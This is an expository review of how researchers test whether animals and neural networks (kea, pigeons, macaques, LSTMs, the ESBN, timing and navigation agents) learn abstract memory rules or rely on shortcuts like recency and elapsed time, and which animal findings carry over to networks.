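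The researchers listed possible strategies and calculated how likely each bird's choices were under each one. In the simplest case, if a bird makes slips at a rate ε and *k* of its *n* choices agree with a strategy, the likelihood is

(1 − ε)^*k* · ε^(*n* − *k*)

With a slip rate of ε = 0.1, each additional choice that a strategy fits multiplies its likelihood by nine. A strategy that fits 34 of 40 choices is therefore favoured over one that fits 30 by about 6,600 to 1. Ravignani and colleagues estimated each bird's slip rate from its rewarded training trials.

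The intended pattern was not the best-fitting strategy for any of the 20 birds. All five kea in the alternating group chose rows in which a B came directly before an A. In the block group, some kea looked for two As at the left end and others for two Bs at the right end. The positions of their pecks on the screen agreed with these strategies. Most pigeons mixed several strategies, up to six in one bird. Ravignani and colleagues use the term "recency" for a rule based on the right end of the row, but all the tiles were visible at once, so the rule does not involve judging how long ago anything appeared.

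The kea still succeeded with longer rows, but so would a bird that looks for two Bs at the right end. It would choose AAAABBBB over ABABABAB, just as it chose AABB over ABAB. A test with blocks of unequal length revealed this shortcut, since AABBB also ends in two Bs, and all 20 birds failed that test.

An average can also hide a shortcut when only some of the test rows expose it. A bird that looks for two Bs at the right end correctly rejects a row of As, but it can't tell a row of Bs from AABB. If rows of As and rows of Bs are equally common and the bird guesses when both choices end in two Bs, it will score 75%. In the block group, almost half of the kea's wrong choices were rows of a single category.

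The same problem can arise in Match-First. An agent that accepts any familiar item will succeed with longer lists if the wrong test items are always new. Changing the list length tests for a strategy only if that strategy gives a wrong answer on some trials.

### Networks that bind symbols

An experimenter can control exactly which items a network has encountered, which is rarely possible with animals. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* used 100 images of written characters and trained networks with 0, 50, 85 or 95 of them withheld. When it withheld any images, it tested the networks only on those. There were four tasks:

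- **Same/different:** decide whether two images are the same.
- **Relational matching:** find the pair of images that has the same relation, "same" or "different", as a given pair.
- **Distribution-of-three:** complete a second row so that it contains the same three images as the first, in any order.
- **Identity rules:** complete a second row so that it follows the pattern of the first, which is ABA, ABB or AAA.

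Same/different needs only two images, so for this task there was also a condition with 98 withheld.

The paper introduces a network called the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN, which keeps the images separate from the part that learns the rule. At each step, the network does the following:

1. An encoder converts the image into a list of 128 numbers, *z*.
2. An LSTM, which never receives the image itself, produces a "key", a list of numbers that can serve as a label for the image's role.
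3. The network compares *z* with every stored image by a dot product (multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results) and converts these scores into weights that sum to 1.
4. It retrieves the weighted average of the keys stored with those images, together with a confidence value that depends on how closely they matched. These become the LSTM's next input.
5. It stores *z* with the new key.

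In the same/different task, only one image is in memory when the second arrives. That image receives all the weight, so the ESBN retrieves the same key whether or not the images match, and only the confidence value differs. Removing the confidence value impaired the ESBN in same/different and relational matching but not in the other two tasks. The paper compares this to the distinction between familiarity and recollection. In the same/different task, the ESBN succeeds with new images by using how strongly the second image matches the one in memory, much as a responder relying on familiarity would.

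The following table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten networks of each type. The Neural Turing Machine and Metalearned Neural Memory are other networks with added memory, while PrediNet and the Relation Net are designed to learn relations.

| Network | Same/different, 95 withheld | Same/different, 98 withheld | Relational matching, 95 withheld | Distribution-of-three, 95 withheld |
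|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Transformer | 100 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 |
| Relation Net | 99.9 | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 |
| PrediNet | 67.2 | 61.6 | 68.4 | 27.8 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 72.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 |
| LSTM | 69.4 | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 66.7 | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

On the identity rules task with 95 images withheld from training, the ESBN scored 99.2%, the Transformer 67.1%, the Neural Turing Machine 64.9% and Metalearned Neural Memory 61.5%.

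Most of these networks can transfer a relation if they train with enough items. With 50 images withheld, all seven network types scored at least 99.7% on same/different. The LSTM scored 96.9% with 85 withheld, but 69.4% with 95 withheld, when it had trained on five images. The Match-First variant that Tsuda and colleagues studied most closely also had five items.

Withholding images also reduced the number of training problems. The same/different task had 420 problems with 15 training images but only 40 with five. The identity rules task allows a fairer comparison because its training sets remained large, at 10,000 and 8,640 problems. The Transformer's accuracy on this task still fell from 92.0% to 67.1%, so the lack of variety among the images itself reduced accuracy.

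The ESBN has a built-in operation that compares each new image with those in memory, whereas an LSTM has to learn from examples how to compare images. The ESBN's advantage therefore shows that transfer becomes much easier when the designer provides the comparison. This is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that variable binding, the ability to attach a general role to any particular item, is necessary for human-like abstraction.

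The tasks also do not put the rule in conflict with recency. In distribution-of-three, the correct choice appeared in the first row but not in the second, so it is the familiar image that the network has gone longest without seeing. ABA and ABB differ in whether the third image last appeared two positions back or one. An agent that could judge precisely how long ago each image appeared could solve all four tasks, even with new images. The ESBN's keys could support this strategy as easily as the rule, because a key can record when an image arrived as well as its role.

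### When the encoder fails

A network can learn a relation and still fail on new items because its encoder does not represent them well. In one of Tsuda and colleagues' experiments, for example, each item is a list of 0s with a single 1. Training changes an input weight in proportion to the value of that input. If item 60 never appears in training, input 60 is always 0, so the weights from it keep their random starting values. When item 60 appears in a test, it sends a random signal into the network.

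In an earlier study of the ESBN, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) avoided this by training the encoder separately on all 100 items. The encoder learned to compress each item into a few numbers and reconstruct it, a task that did not involve the rule. The rest of the network then learned distribution-of-three from as few as three items, which allow only 36 different problems. The ESBN transferred the rule almost perfectly to the other 97 items, which only the encoder had been trained on, while an LSTM and a simplified Neural Turing Machine did not.

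In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, the encoder was trained with the rest of the network on only the training images, so the researchers normalised its output. They subtracted from each number in *z* its average over the images in the problem, then divided by the standard deviation. Without normalisation, the ESBN scored 99.98% on distribution-of-three when no images were withheld from training, but 62.0% when 95 were withheld. With normalisation, it scored 99.7% with 95 withheld, so the lower score did not come from an inability to learn the rule.

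The encoder can cause such a loss. Suppose it converts two new images into the vectors (9, 10) and (10, 9). The dot product of the first with itself is 181, and with the second it is 180, so the matching image receives only 73% of the weight. Normalisation turns the vectors into (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the dot products become 2 and −2, and the matching image receives 98%.

Without normalisation, the confidence value would also be misleading. If the training images gave dot products of about 2 for "same" and 0 for "different", the network might have learned a cut-off near 1. Dot products of 181 and 180 are both far above that, so the network would answer "same" to every new pair. An experimenter who looked only at the answers could mistake this for a strategy of accepting anything familiar.

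Normalisation can also make the task easier than it appears. If a problem's two images are identical, each equals their average, so normalisation turns both into the same constant list of numbers, whatever the images show. The network can recognise that list without learning to compare images. This may be why normalisation raised the Relation Net's score on same/different from 50.5% to 99.9% with 95 images withheld, and the Transformer's from 73.7% to 100%.

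Changing the encoder can help locate a failure. When the researchers used a random projection, which mixes the pixels with random weights, the ESBN transferred about equally well, but the Transformer did significantly worse. Researchers can also use a fixed encoder already trained on many other images, as Shetty and Kreiman did. It also helps to check first that the network can tell the new items apart without distractors. If it can't, its errors in Match-First are weak evidence about its strategy.

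Tsuda and colleagues' networks would be hard to test with new items for the same reason. The networks that received five-digit lists have no input for a sixth item. Those that received items as numbers from 1 to 5 could receive a 6, but it would be outside their training range.

### Agents that measure time

Changing the timing avoids the encoder problem because the items stay the same. But an agent that relies on elapsed time may still succeed at new durations.

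In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. Two cues flashed in turn on a simulated screen, and the agent then had to wait as long as the interval between the flashes before moving its gaze to a target. The training intervals ran from 10 to 100 video frames in steps of 10, or 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. An agent could have memorised ten separate waiting times, so the researchers also tested intervals absent from training.

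An agent with an LSTM reproduced the new intervals accurately, including some outside the training range. Its internal activity rose between the two flashes and fell after the second, returning to its starting level after an equal interval.

In this task, elapsed time determines the correct answer, so timing is not a shortcut. The experiment still shows that a recurrent network can learn to measure time in a way that works for untrained durations. An agent in Match-First could therefore compare an item's age with the time since the list began, as the counting agent described earlier does with numbers of items, and changing the delays would not reveal that it was doing so.

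Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent without recurrent memory, which had to choose each action from the current image alone. It learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, by using the position of its gaze to track time. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path, going farther when the interval was longer. At the second flash, it turned onto another path, which led to the target.

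The agent without an LSTM generalised less well to new intervals than the one with an LSTM. It also waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest. Even so, an agent without internal memory may still be able to use elapsed time. If it can move its gaze or position, the experimenter also has to record those movements.

### Navigation at new speeds

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used changes of speed to rule out a timing strategy. Their agents moved along a simulated track 200 units long and earned a reward for stopping between 95 and 105. On half the trials, a signal marked this zone. On the others, the agent could find the zone by adding up its speed at each step to track its position or, at the usual speeds, by stopping after a fixed time.

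The researchers tested the agents at half and at twice the training speeds. An agent that timed its stop from the start of the track would stop at about position 50 at half speed and reach the end of the track, at position 200, at double speed. If it started timing when it left the dark box at the beginning of the track, at position 30, it would stop at about 65 and 170. The agents still stopped in the reward zone, even without the signal. This is strong evidence against a timing strategy, because an agent using one would have stopped in particular wrong places as well as scoring lower.

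To find out which connections the agents needed, Hawes and Nolan then split the matrix of recurrent connections into components ordered by strength and rebuilt the network from the strongest ones. A network with five components earned over 75% of the rewards at the training speeds. But at half speed, even a network with 128 components earned no rewards on trials without the signal. The weaker components helped correct errors in the network's estimate of its position when the speed changed. Tests of the reduced networks at the training speeds alone would not have revealed most of this contribution.

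The reduced networks' errors are also evidence against a hidden timing strategy. At half speed, the networks tended to stop too late or not at all, and at double speed they stopped too early. An agent that relied on timing would have made the opposite errors.

### Changing the tempo of a matching task

In Match-First, the experimenter can run a similar test by presenting the items faster or slower. Suppose that the traces in the opening example fade with time instead of with each item, and that the agent trained with one item per second. With one item every two seconds, the sample's trace has faded to 0.12 by the time of the test. The agent rejects almost every sample and accepts 37% of the distractors at lag 2. A rule-follower and an agent that looks three items back would both answer as before.

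Changing the tempo or lengthening the delay before the test item can rule out recency measured in seconds, but not recency measured in items. Changing the list length can rule out both, unless the agent adjusts for the length or duration of the list.

An agent may also fail at a new tempo for reasons unrelated to its strategy. Tsuda and colleagues' networks, for example, could treat a blank inserted into a list as the step that separates trials, so the experimenter would need to train them with a different boundary signal. Even then, a network may be unable to read its memory at an unfamiliar delay, as happened with Tyulmankov and colleagues' LSTM.

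### What each kind of transfer excludes

The table below applies to Match-First when some of the wrong test items are distractors from the same list. "Success" means that the agent stays accurate on both matches and these distractors.

| Change at test | Success excludes | What can still succeed | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Memorised combinations | Precise recency, fixed lag | Encoder does not represent the items well |
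| New list length | Fixed lag, fixed range of trace strengths | Memorised pairs, recency adjusted for list length | More forgetting, unfamiliar number of steps |
| New tempo or delay | Fixed range of elapsed times | Memorised pairs, fixed lag, timing relative to the whole list | More forgetting, blanks that resemble a trial boundary |
| Sample also appears among the distractors | Strategies that use only the latest appearance | Memorised pairs, comparison with the item three back | Unfamiliar arrangement |
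| New items and new list length together | Memorised combinations, fixed lag, fixed range of trace strengths | Recency adjusted for list length | Any of the causes for either change |

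## Which animal findings carry over to networks

A finding from animals can fail to carry over to networks in two ways. The network may not show the behaviour, or it may show it with a different cause. The second is harder to notice because the network makes the same errors as the animal.

| Finding in animals | Does it appear in networks? | Cause in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted serial position curve in Match-First | Yes, partway through training | With items given as numbers, probably a distorted memory of the first item; otherwise unclear |
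| Memory loss over an empty delay | Not in the image-memory network | – |
| Interference from earlier items | Within a trial, yes; across trials, barely tested | Not isolated |
| Lower accuracy with small item sets | No clear sign | – |
| Differences between individuals | Yes | Chance differences in training are enough |
| Stronger recency bias with familiar stimuli | Untested | – |
| Bias from the previous stimulus | Yes | At least two different causes |

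### The tilted curve

The monkeys' error pattern in Match-First carries over to networks. Tsuda and colleagues found that partly trained LSTMs also made more false alarms to early distractors than to late ones. However, the pattern is weaker evidence that monkeys use a recency strategy than it once seemed. When the items were numbers, only the two end items produced the pattern, which a recency strategy does not predict.

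The explanation for the LSTMs' tilt may not apply to monkeys either. It requires the second item of a list to distort the memory of the first, which cannot explain why Wittig and Richmond's monkeys made more false alarms to recent pictures from a preceding list. Tsuda and colleagues analysed the cause of the tilt only in Match-First.

The evidence also comes from only one type of network. Shetty and Kreiman always presented the lure in the same time slot, and Gong's study of language models combined lures from both sides of the target, so neither study provides a comparable curve.

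### Empty delays

Monkeys' memories of a location become less precise while they wait, even if nothing else appears. In *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* (2026), three macaques saw a stimulus at one of up to 16 locations, waited 1.5 to 3 seconds and then looked towards the remembered location. Their errors grew with the delay. The researchers take this as a sign of diffusion, in which random changes in neural activity gradually shift the remembered location. If the shifts are independent, the spread of remembered locations grows with the square root of time, so doubling the delay increases the spread by about 41%.

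Shetty and Kreiman's network showed no such loss, largely because it was designed so that memories shrink during a blank but do not drift at random. In the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet that they trained for comparison, memories do not decay during blanks. Shetty and Kreiman's network also only had to answer "yes" or "no" about photographs, so a small loss of precision might not have affected its answers. Adding random noise to the memory at every time step, or asking the network to report a remembered location, would make the comparison fairer.

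Many forgetting curves from monkeys are unsuitable for this comparison because the monkeys saw other images during the delay. In *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, for example, monkeys saw an image again after 1 to 64 trials, or 4.5 seconds to 4.8 minutes. They recognised fewer images at longer intervals, but longer intervals also contained more intervening images.

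### Interference from earlier trials

The Psychonomic Society's *Simian memory has no time for decay* describes how Devkar and Wright (2016) separated these two factors. After monkeys had learned a same/different task with over 1,000 photographs, the researchers gave them test trials containing a picture that had appeared 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 trials earlier. The monkeys performed worse when fewer trials had intervened, but elapsed time made no difference, even in a second experiment with longer delays. In a third experiment, new pictures interfered more than familiar ones, perhaps because the monkeys remembered the new ones better.

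In a companion study, pigeons' interference depended instead on the delay within the trial divided by the time since the interfering picture, so a 10-second delay with an interfering picture 20 seconds ago should be as hard as a 20-second delay with one 40 seconds ago. Time does not affect humans in this task, according to the Psychonomic Society. A trace that weakens with each item is therefore a better model of interference in monkeys, and one that weakens with time may be better for pigeons.

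We cannot tell which of the two patterns Tsuda and colleagues' LSTMs follow, because every item took exactly one time step. Their Same-Different task is a limited test of interference itself, since a false "yes" in it can only come from an earlier trial. The first tests with two items showed no clear recency-like slope, but testing was sparse and may have missed one.

Shetty and Kreiman's network resembles monkeys and humans more closely, because its false alarms within a trial rose with the number of images and hardly at all with time. But the network wrongly accepted images it had never been shown, whereas the monkeys had trouble with pictures that had appeared before.

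The network seemed to avoid interference between trials. Shetty and Kreiman ran it through sessions of forty short trials without clearing its memory, and rotated the order so that each trial appeared in every position. From the first ten trials to the last ten, performance changed by −0.08 to +0.50 percentage points, depending on the task and condition. At the start of each trial, the network reduces its stored memories by a factor it learned in training, and some training exercises used images from earlier trials as wrong answers. In the study by Yakovlev and colleagues, the monkeys that seemed to reset their memory between trials had also learned to reject old images.

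Comparing the first ten trials with the last ten could miss interference that built up within the first few trials, because it would affect both groups. Inserting an image from an earlier trial as a lure, as Devkar and Wright did, would test for interference more directly.

### Small item sets

The LSTMs show no clear sign of the monkeys' difficulty with small item sets. Tsuda and colleagues report that in Match-Any, the LSTMs had particular trouble with the larger set of 100 items.

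The way the networks received the items may explain the difference. Each item was a single number, so a network had to learn to tell 57 from 58, whereas a monkey already has a visual system that can tell a hundred photographs apart. Suppose a unit's response is the hyperbolic tangent of the item number times a weight, a function that levels off at 1. With a weight of 0.1, the unit responds to items 1 and 2 with 0.10 and 0.20, but to both 57 and 58 with more than 0.9999. A weight of 0.01 avoids this, but the responses to 57 and 58 are still close together, at 0.515 and 0.523.

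A larger set reduces interference but makes the items harder for these networks to distinguish, and the second effect may have hidden the first. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training a network on 100 items and then testing it on lists drawn from five of them. The network's ability to distinguish the items would stay the same, but each item would be more likely to have appeared in the previous trial.

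### Differences between individuals

Monkeys with similar training can differ considerably in memory. After 64 intervening trials, one monkey in *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex* recognised 54% of repeated images and the other 27%. The better monkey also called fewer new images familiar, 7% compared with 13%. Their d′ scores are therefore about 1.6 and 0.5, so they differed in memory, not just in willingness to answer "familiar".

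Individual differences appear in networks too. When the items had no built-in order, LSTMs of the same size and with the same amount of training confused different pairs of items. Random differences in starting weights and training trials were enough to cause this, so different error patterns in two monkeys need not reflect different abilities or upbringing. But the variation was in which items the networks confused, so it does not explain why one monkey remembers for longer than another.

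### Familiar stimuli and recency

In some tasks, familiarity makes monkeys rely more on recent information. In *Familiarity with visual stimuli boosts recency bias in macaques*, Brunet and Jagadeesh (2019) trained two macaques to watch a half-second cue and then choose which of two pictures matched it. Some cues were five frames from an 11-frame animation that turned one picture into the other. If the frames came from the middle, neither picture was correct, and the monkeys received a reward at random on half of these trials.

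Both monkeys slightly favoured the picture that the end of the cue resembled. Brunet and Jagadeesh compared 163 pairs of sessions in which a monkey worked with the same two pictures for the first and second time. Converted from their index into percentages, the results on the ambiguous trials were:

| Monkey | Choices that followed the end of the cue, first session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
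| B | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| S | 53.1% | 55.0% |

The rewards in the first session did not explain the increase. The increase was statistically significant in both monkeys only when the sessions were four to six days apart. Some groups were small, so the best interval is uncertain.

"Recency" here refers to the end of one short cue, not to an item's position in a list. Brunet and Jagadeesh suggest that a monkey that has watched the transformation before may anticipate the next frame. If so, the bias comes from expectation rather than from a stronger memory of the last frame. The experiment therefore does not show that familiar pictures would increase recency errors in Match-First.

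A network with fixed weights and a memory that is cleared before each session could not show such an effect, because it would retain nothing from the first session. A suitable test would let the weights keep changing. Tsuda and colleagues' numerical inputs would make the test easy to set up, since the numbers 1 to 11 could represent the frames and a sequence such as 4-5-6-7-8 could represent an ambiguous cue.

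### One learning course for monkeys and humans

Tsuda and colleagues propose that monkeys and humans may be at different points in the same course of learning. Their main evidence is that training alone took the networks from random answers to monkey-like errors and then to human-like ones, while the task and rewards stayed the same.

The proposal fits a suggestion by Wittig and colleagues that understanding the task might contribute to the difference between the species. The networks reached the human-like pattern without language, so under this proposal language may speed up learning without creating a separate strategy.

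One objection, which Tsuda and colleagues acknowledge, is that the monkeys had months of shaping and the humans had instructions, while the networks had neither. Shaping could change the course of learning as well as its starting point. For example, a monkey that had first learned to accept immediate repetitions might begin Match-First by accepting the last distractor most often, which would reverse the slope of the curve. Training networks on Same-Different before Match-First would show whether this happens.

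Instructions might also let humans skip the intermediate stage. *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys* raises the possibility that learning from reward and learning from verbal instruction lead to different mental operations. It compared the two species on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires subjects to adapt when the rule changes. Both used similar overall strategies, but differences in their decision criteria explained the monkeys' poorer performance. Learning from reward instead of instruction therefore need not produce an entirely different strategy, but the result does not show that more training would make monkeys behave like humans.

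Tsuda and colleagues also found the resemblance between networks and monkeys by searching across seven network sizes and seven stages of training, or 49 combinations for each variant. They concentrated on the 25-unit network because its behaviour over training resembled that of both species. The choice of size matters little in Match-First with five items and lists of four, where all sizes went through the same stages. The choice of stage matters more, because a network that improves from 50% to nearly 100% must match the monkeys' accuracy at some point, so only its errors at that point are informative.

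A stricter test would be to choose the stage using one task and then use it to predict the errors in another. The published networks can't be tested this way because each learned only one variant, whereas Wittig and Richmond's monkeys performed variants of two tasks.

The accuracy results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that humans and monkeys differ only in how far they have learned. If that were so, the species with the less mature strategy should be less accurate, but the two scored similarly on most variants, even though their errors often differed. Network size might explain this. In some variants, only the smaller networks seemed to go through the recency-like phase, so two learners with different capacities could be equally accurate and still make different errors. But the difference between the species would then come from capacity, not simply from how far each had learned.

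Following the same monkeys through training would be the best test. The proposal implies that their curve should flatten as their accuracy approaches 100%.

### Three predictions for monkeys

Tsuda and colleagues derive three predictions from their networks and present all three as untested. The 2026 macaque studies of history effects do not test them, because the monkeys had to remember locations rather than compare a picture with the first one in a list.

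Monkeys' false alarms to lists of the form X-A-X-A should depend strongly on which picture comes first. Five pictures give 20 combinations of first picture and test picture. These lists make up 8% of trials in the mix described earlier for the networks, so a monkey that gives false alarms on 30% of them would need about 8,300 trials in total to average ten errors per combination. If the original records identify the pictures, they may already contain enough trials.

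Evenly distributed errors would support the recency account, and Tsuda and colleagues suggest that earlier experience or shaping might then be responsible. An uneven distribution would be harder to interpret, because an agent that judges recency but confuses similar items would also produce one.

Monkeys should learn Match-First faster if they receive small rewards for accepting distractors, with larger rewards for early distractors than for late ones. However, they might keep accepting distractors after these rewards stop, much as the rats in Maor and colleagues' study kept following an old rule. Faster learning would also be weak evidence for a common course, because graded rewards give any learner more information about position.

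Recordings from many neurons in the prefrontal cortex should show the same organisation of activity as in the networks, with separate clusters for different combinations of first and last picture. The arrangement of these clusters should be consistent across animals if the brain represents pictures by their similarity, but it may vary between animals if the brain represents all pictures as equally different.

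Either arrangement would fit one of the network models, so a more demanding test would check whether monkeys also show two patterns found in the networks. In the networks, the effects of the first and second items on activity become more distinct during training, and items with closer clusters cause more confusion. Finding neither pattern in monkeys would count against the proposed explanation.

### History effects in monkeys' working memory

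Earlier trials can also distort what a subject remembers without causing a false "yes". In serial dependence, the subject's report shifts towards the previous stimulus (attraction) or away from it (repulsion). Long-term history dependence is a similar shift towards or away from the stimuli of many earlier trials.

In *The effect of systemic ketamine on working memory history dependencies* (2026), four macaques remembered a location during a delay and then looked towards it. In each session, the locations clustered around two opposite points. The monkeys' reports mostly shifted away from both the previous location and the long-term distribution, although the researchers had expected attraction.

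The abstract describes this as contrary to earlier findings in humans, but the contrast is clearer for the effect of the previous stimulus than for long-term effects. In *A Bayesian and efficient observer model explains concurrent attractive and repulsive history* (2020), people's judgements of orientation shifted towards the previous stimulus but away from the one four trials back. An earlier version of the ketamine abstract, by Chatzimichail, Tschiersch and colleagues (2025), also described long-term repulsion as the known pattern in both species.

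The new result also conflicts with *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands*, in which three macaques performed the same kind of task and their reports shifted towards earlier locations. The distribution of locations may have contributed to the difference. With two opposite clusters, consecutive locations are usually either close together or nearly opposite, and the direction of the bias may depend on the distance between them.

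Opposing processes could also reverse the direction. *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making* (Shan, Hajonides and Myers, 2025) discusses a model in which adaptation, a reduced neural response after recent stimulation, causes repulsion when a stimulus enters memory, and attraction then arises during the decision. For example, if adaptation shifts a report 2° away from the previous stimulus, a 3° shift towards it during the decision leaves 1° of attraction, while a 1° shift leaves 1° of repulsion.

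Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which help neurons excite one another. It reduced the monkeys' repulsion from the previous location but increased their repulsion from the long-term distribution. The researchers conclude that these two biases have distinct mechanisms.

They then trained recurrent networks on the same task with the same distribution of locations. The networks had excitatory and inhibitory neurons, adaptation, changeable connections and currents modelled on those of NMDA receptors. To imitate ketamine, they removed the NMDA currents and reduced adaptation in the trained networks. This reproduced both changes.

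This agreement goes further than a similar error curve because it includes the effect of an intervention. But the researchers chose mechanisms known from biology and made two changes to imitate one drug. The abstract does not report the effect of each change alone, so it is unclear whether both were necessary or which bias each affected. The same test is not possible in an ordinary LSTM, which has no NMDA currents to remove.

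### The same bias from different causes

Similar behaviour in networks can have different causes, and serial dependence is an example. *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* (2026) describes two models by the same research group. In the earlier one, SDNet, a recurrent network makes perceptual decisions and keeps a trace of past decisions, which pulls later ones towards them. The newer networks make no perceptual decisions and were trained only to reconstruct clean video frames from noisy ones, yet they also developed serial dependence.

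A short calculation shows why removing noise can have this effect. Suppose each frame has noise with variance σ², and the scene changes between frames with variance τ². The best weighted average of the two noisy frames gives the previous one the weight

*w* = σ² / (2σ² + τ²)

The weight on the previous frame, *w*, is 1/2 if the scene does not change. If the variance of the change is twice that of the noise, *w* is 1/4. With very little noise, *w* is close to 0. A network that learns this weighting will be biased towards the previous frame whenever the scene changes, and the bias will be stronger when its input is noisy.

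In people, the effect of an earlier stimulus also depends on its role. In *A direct neural signature of serial dependence in working memory* (2025), ten participants remembered the directions of two moving dot patterns on each trial and then reported the one that a cue indicated. Their reports shifted by up to about 3.5° towards the direction they had reported on the previous trial, but not reliably towards the one they had not been asked to report. Averaging recent stimuli regardless of their role would not produce this difference, but a trace of past decisions could.

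An experimenter could test the two explanations further by having subjects watch some stimuli without judging them. These stimuli should affect the next report if the bias comes from combining successive noisy inputs, but not if it comes only from past decisions.
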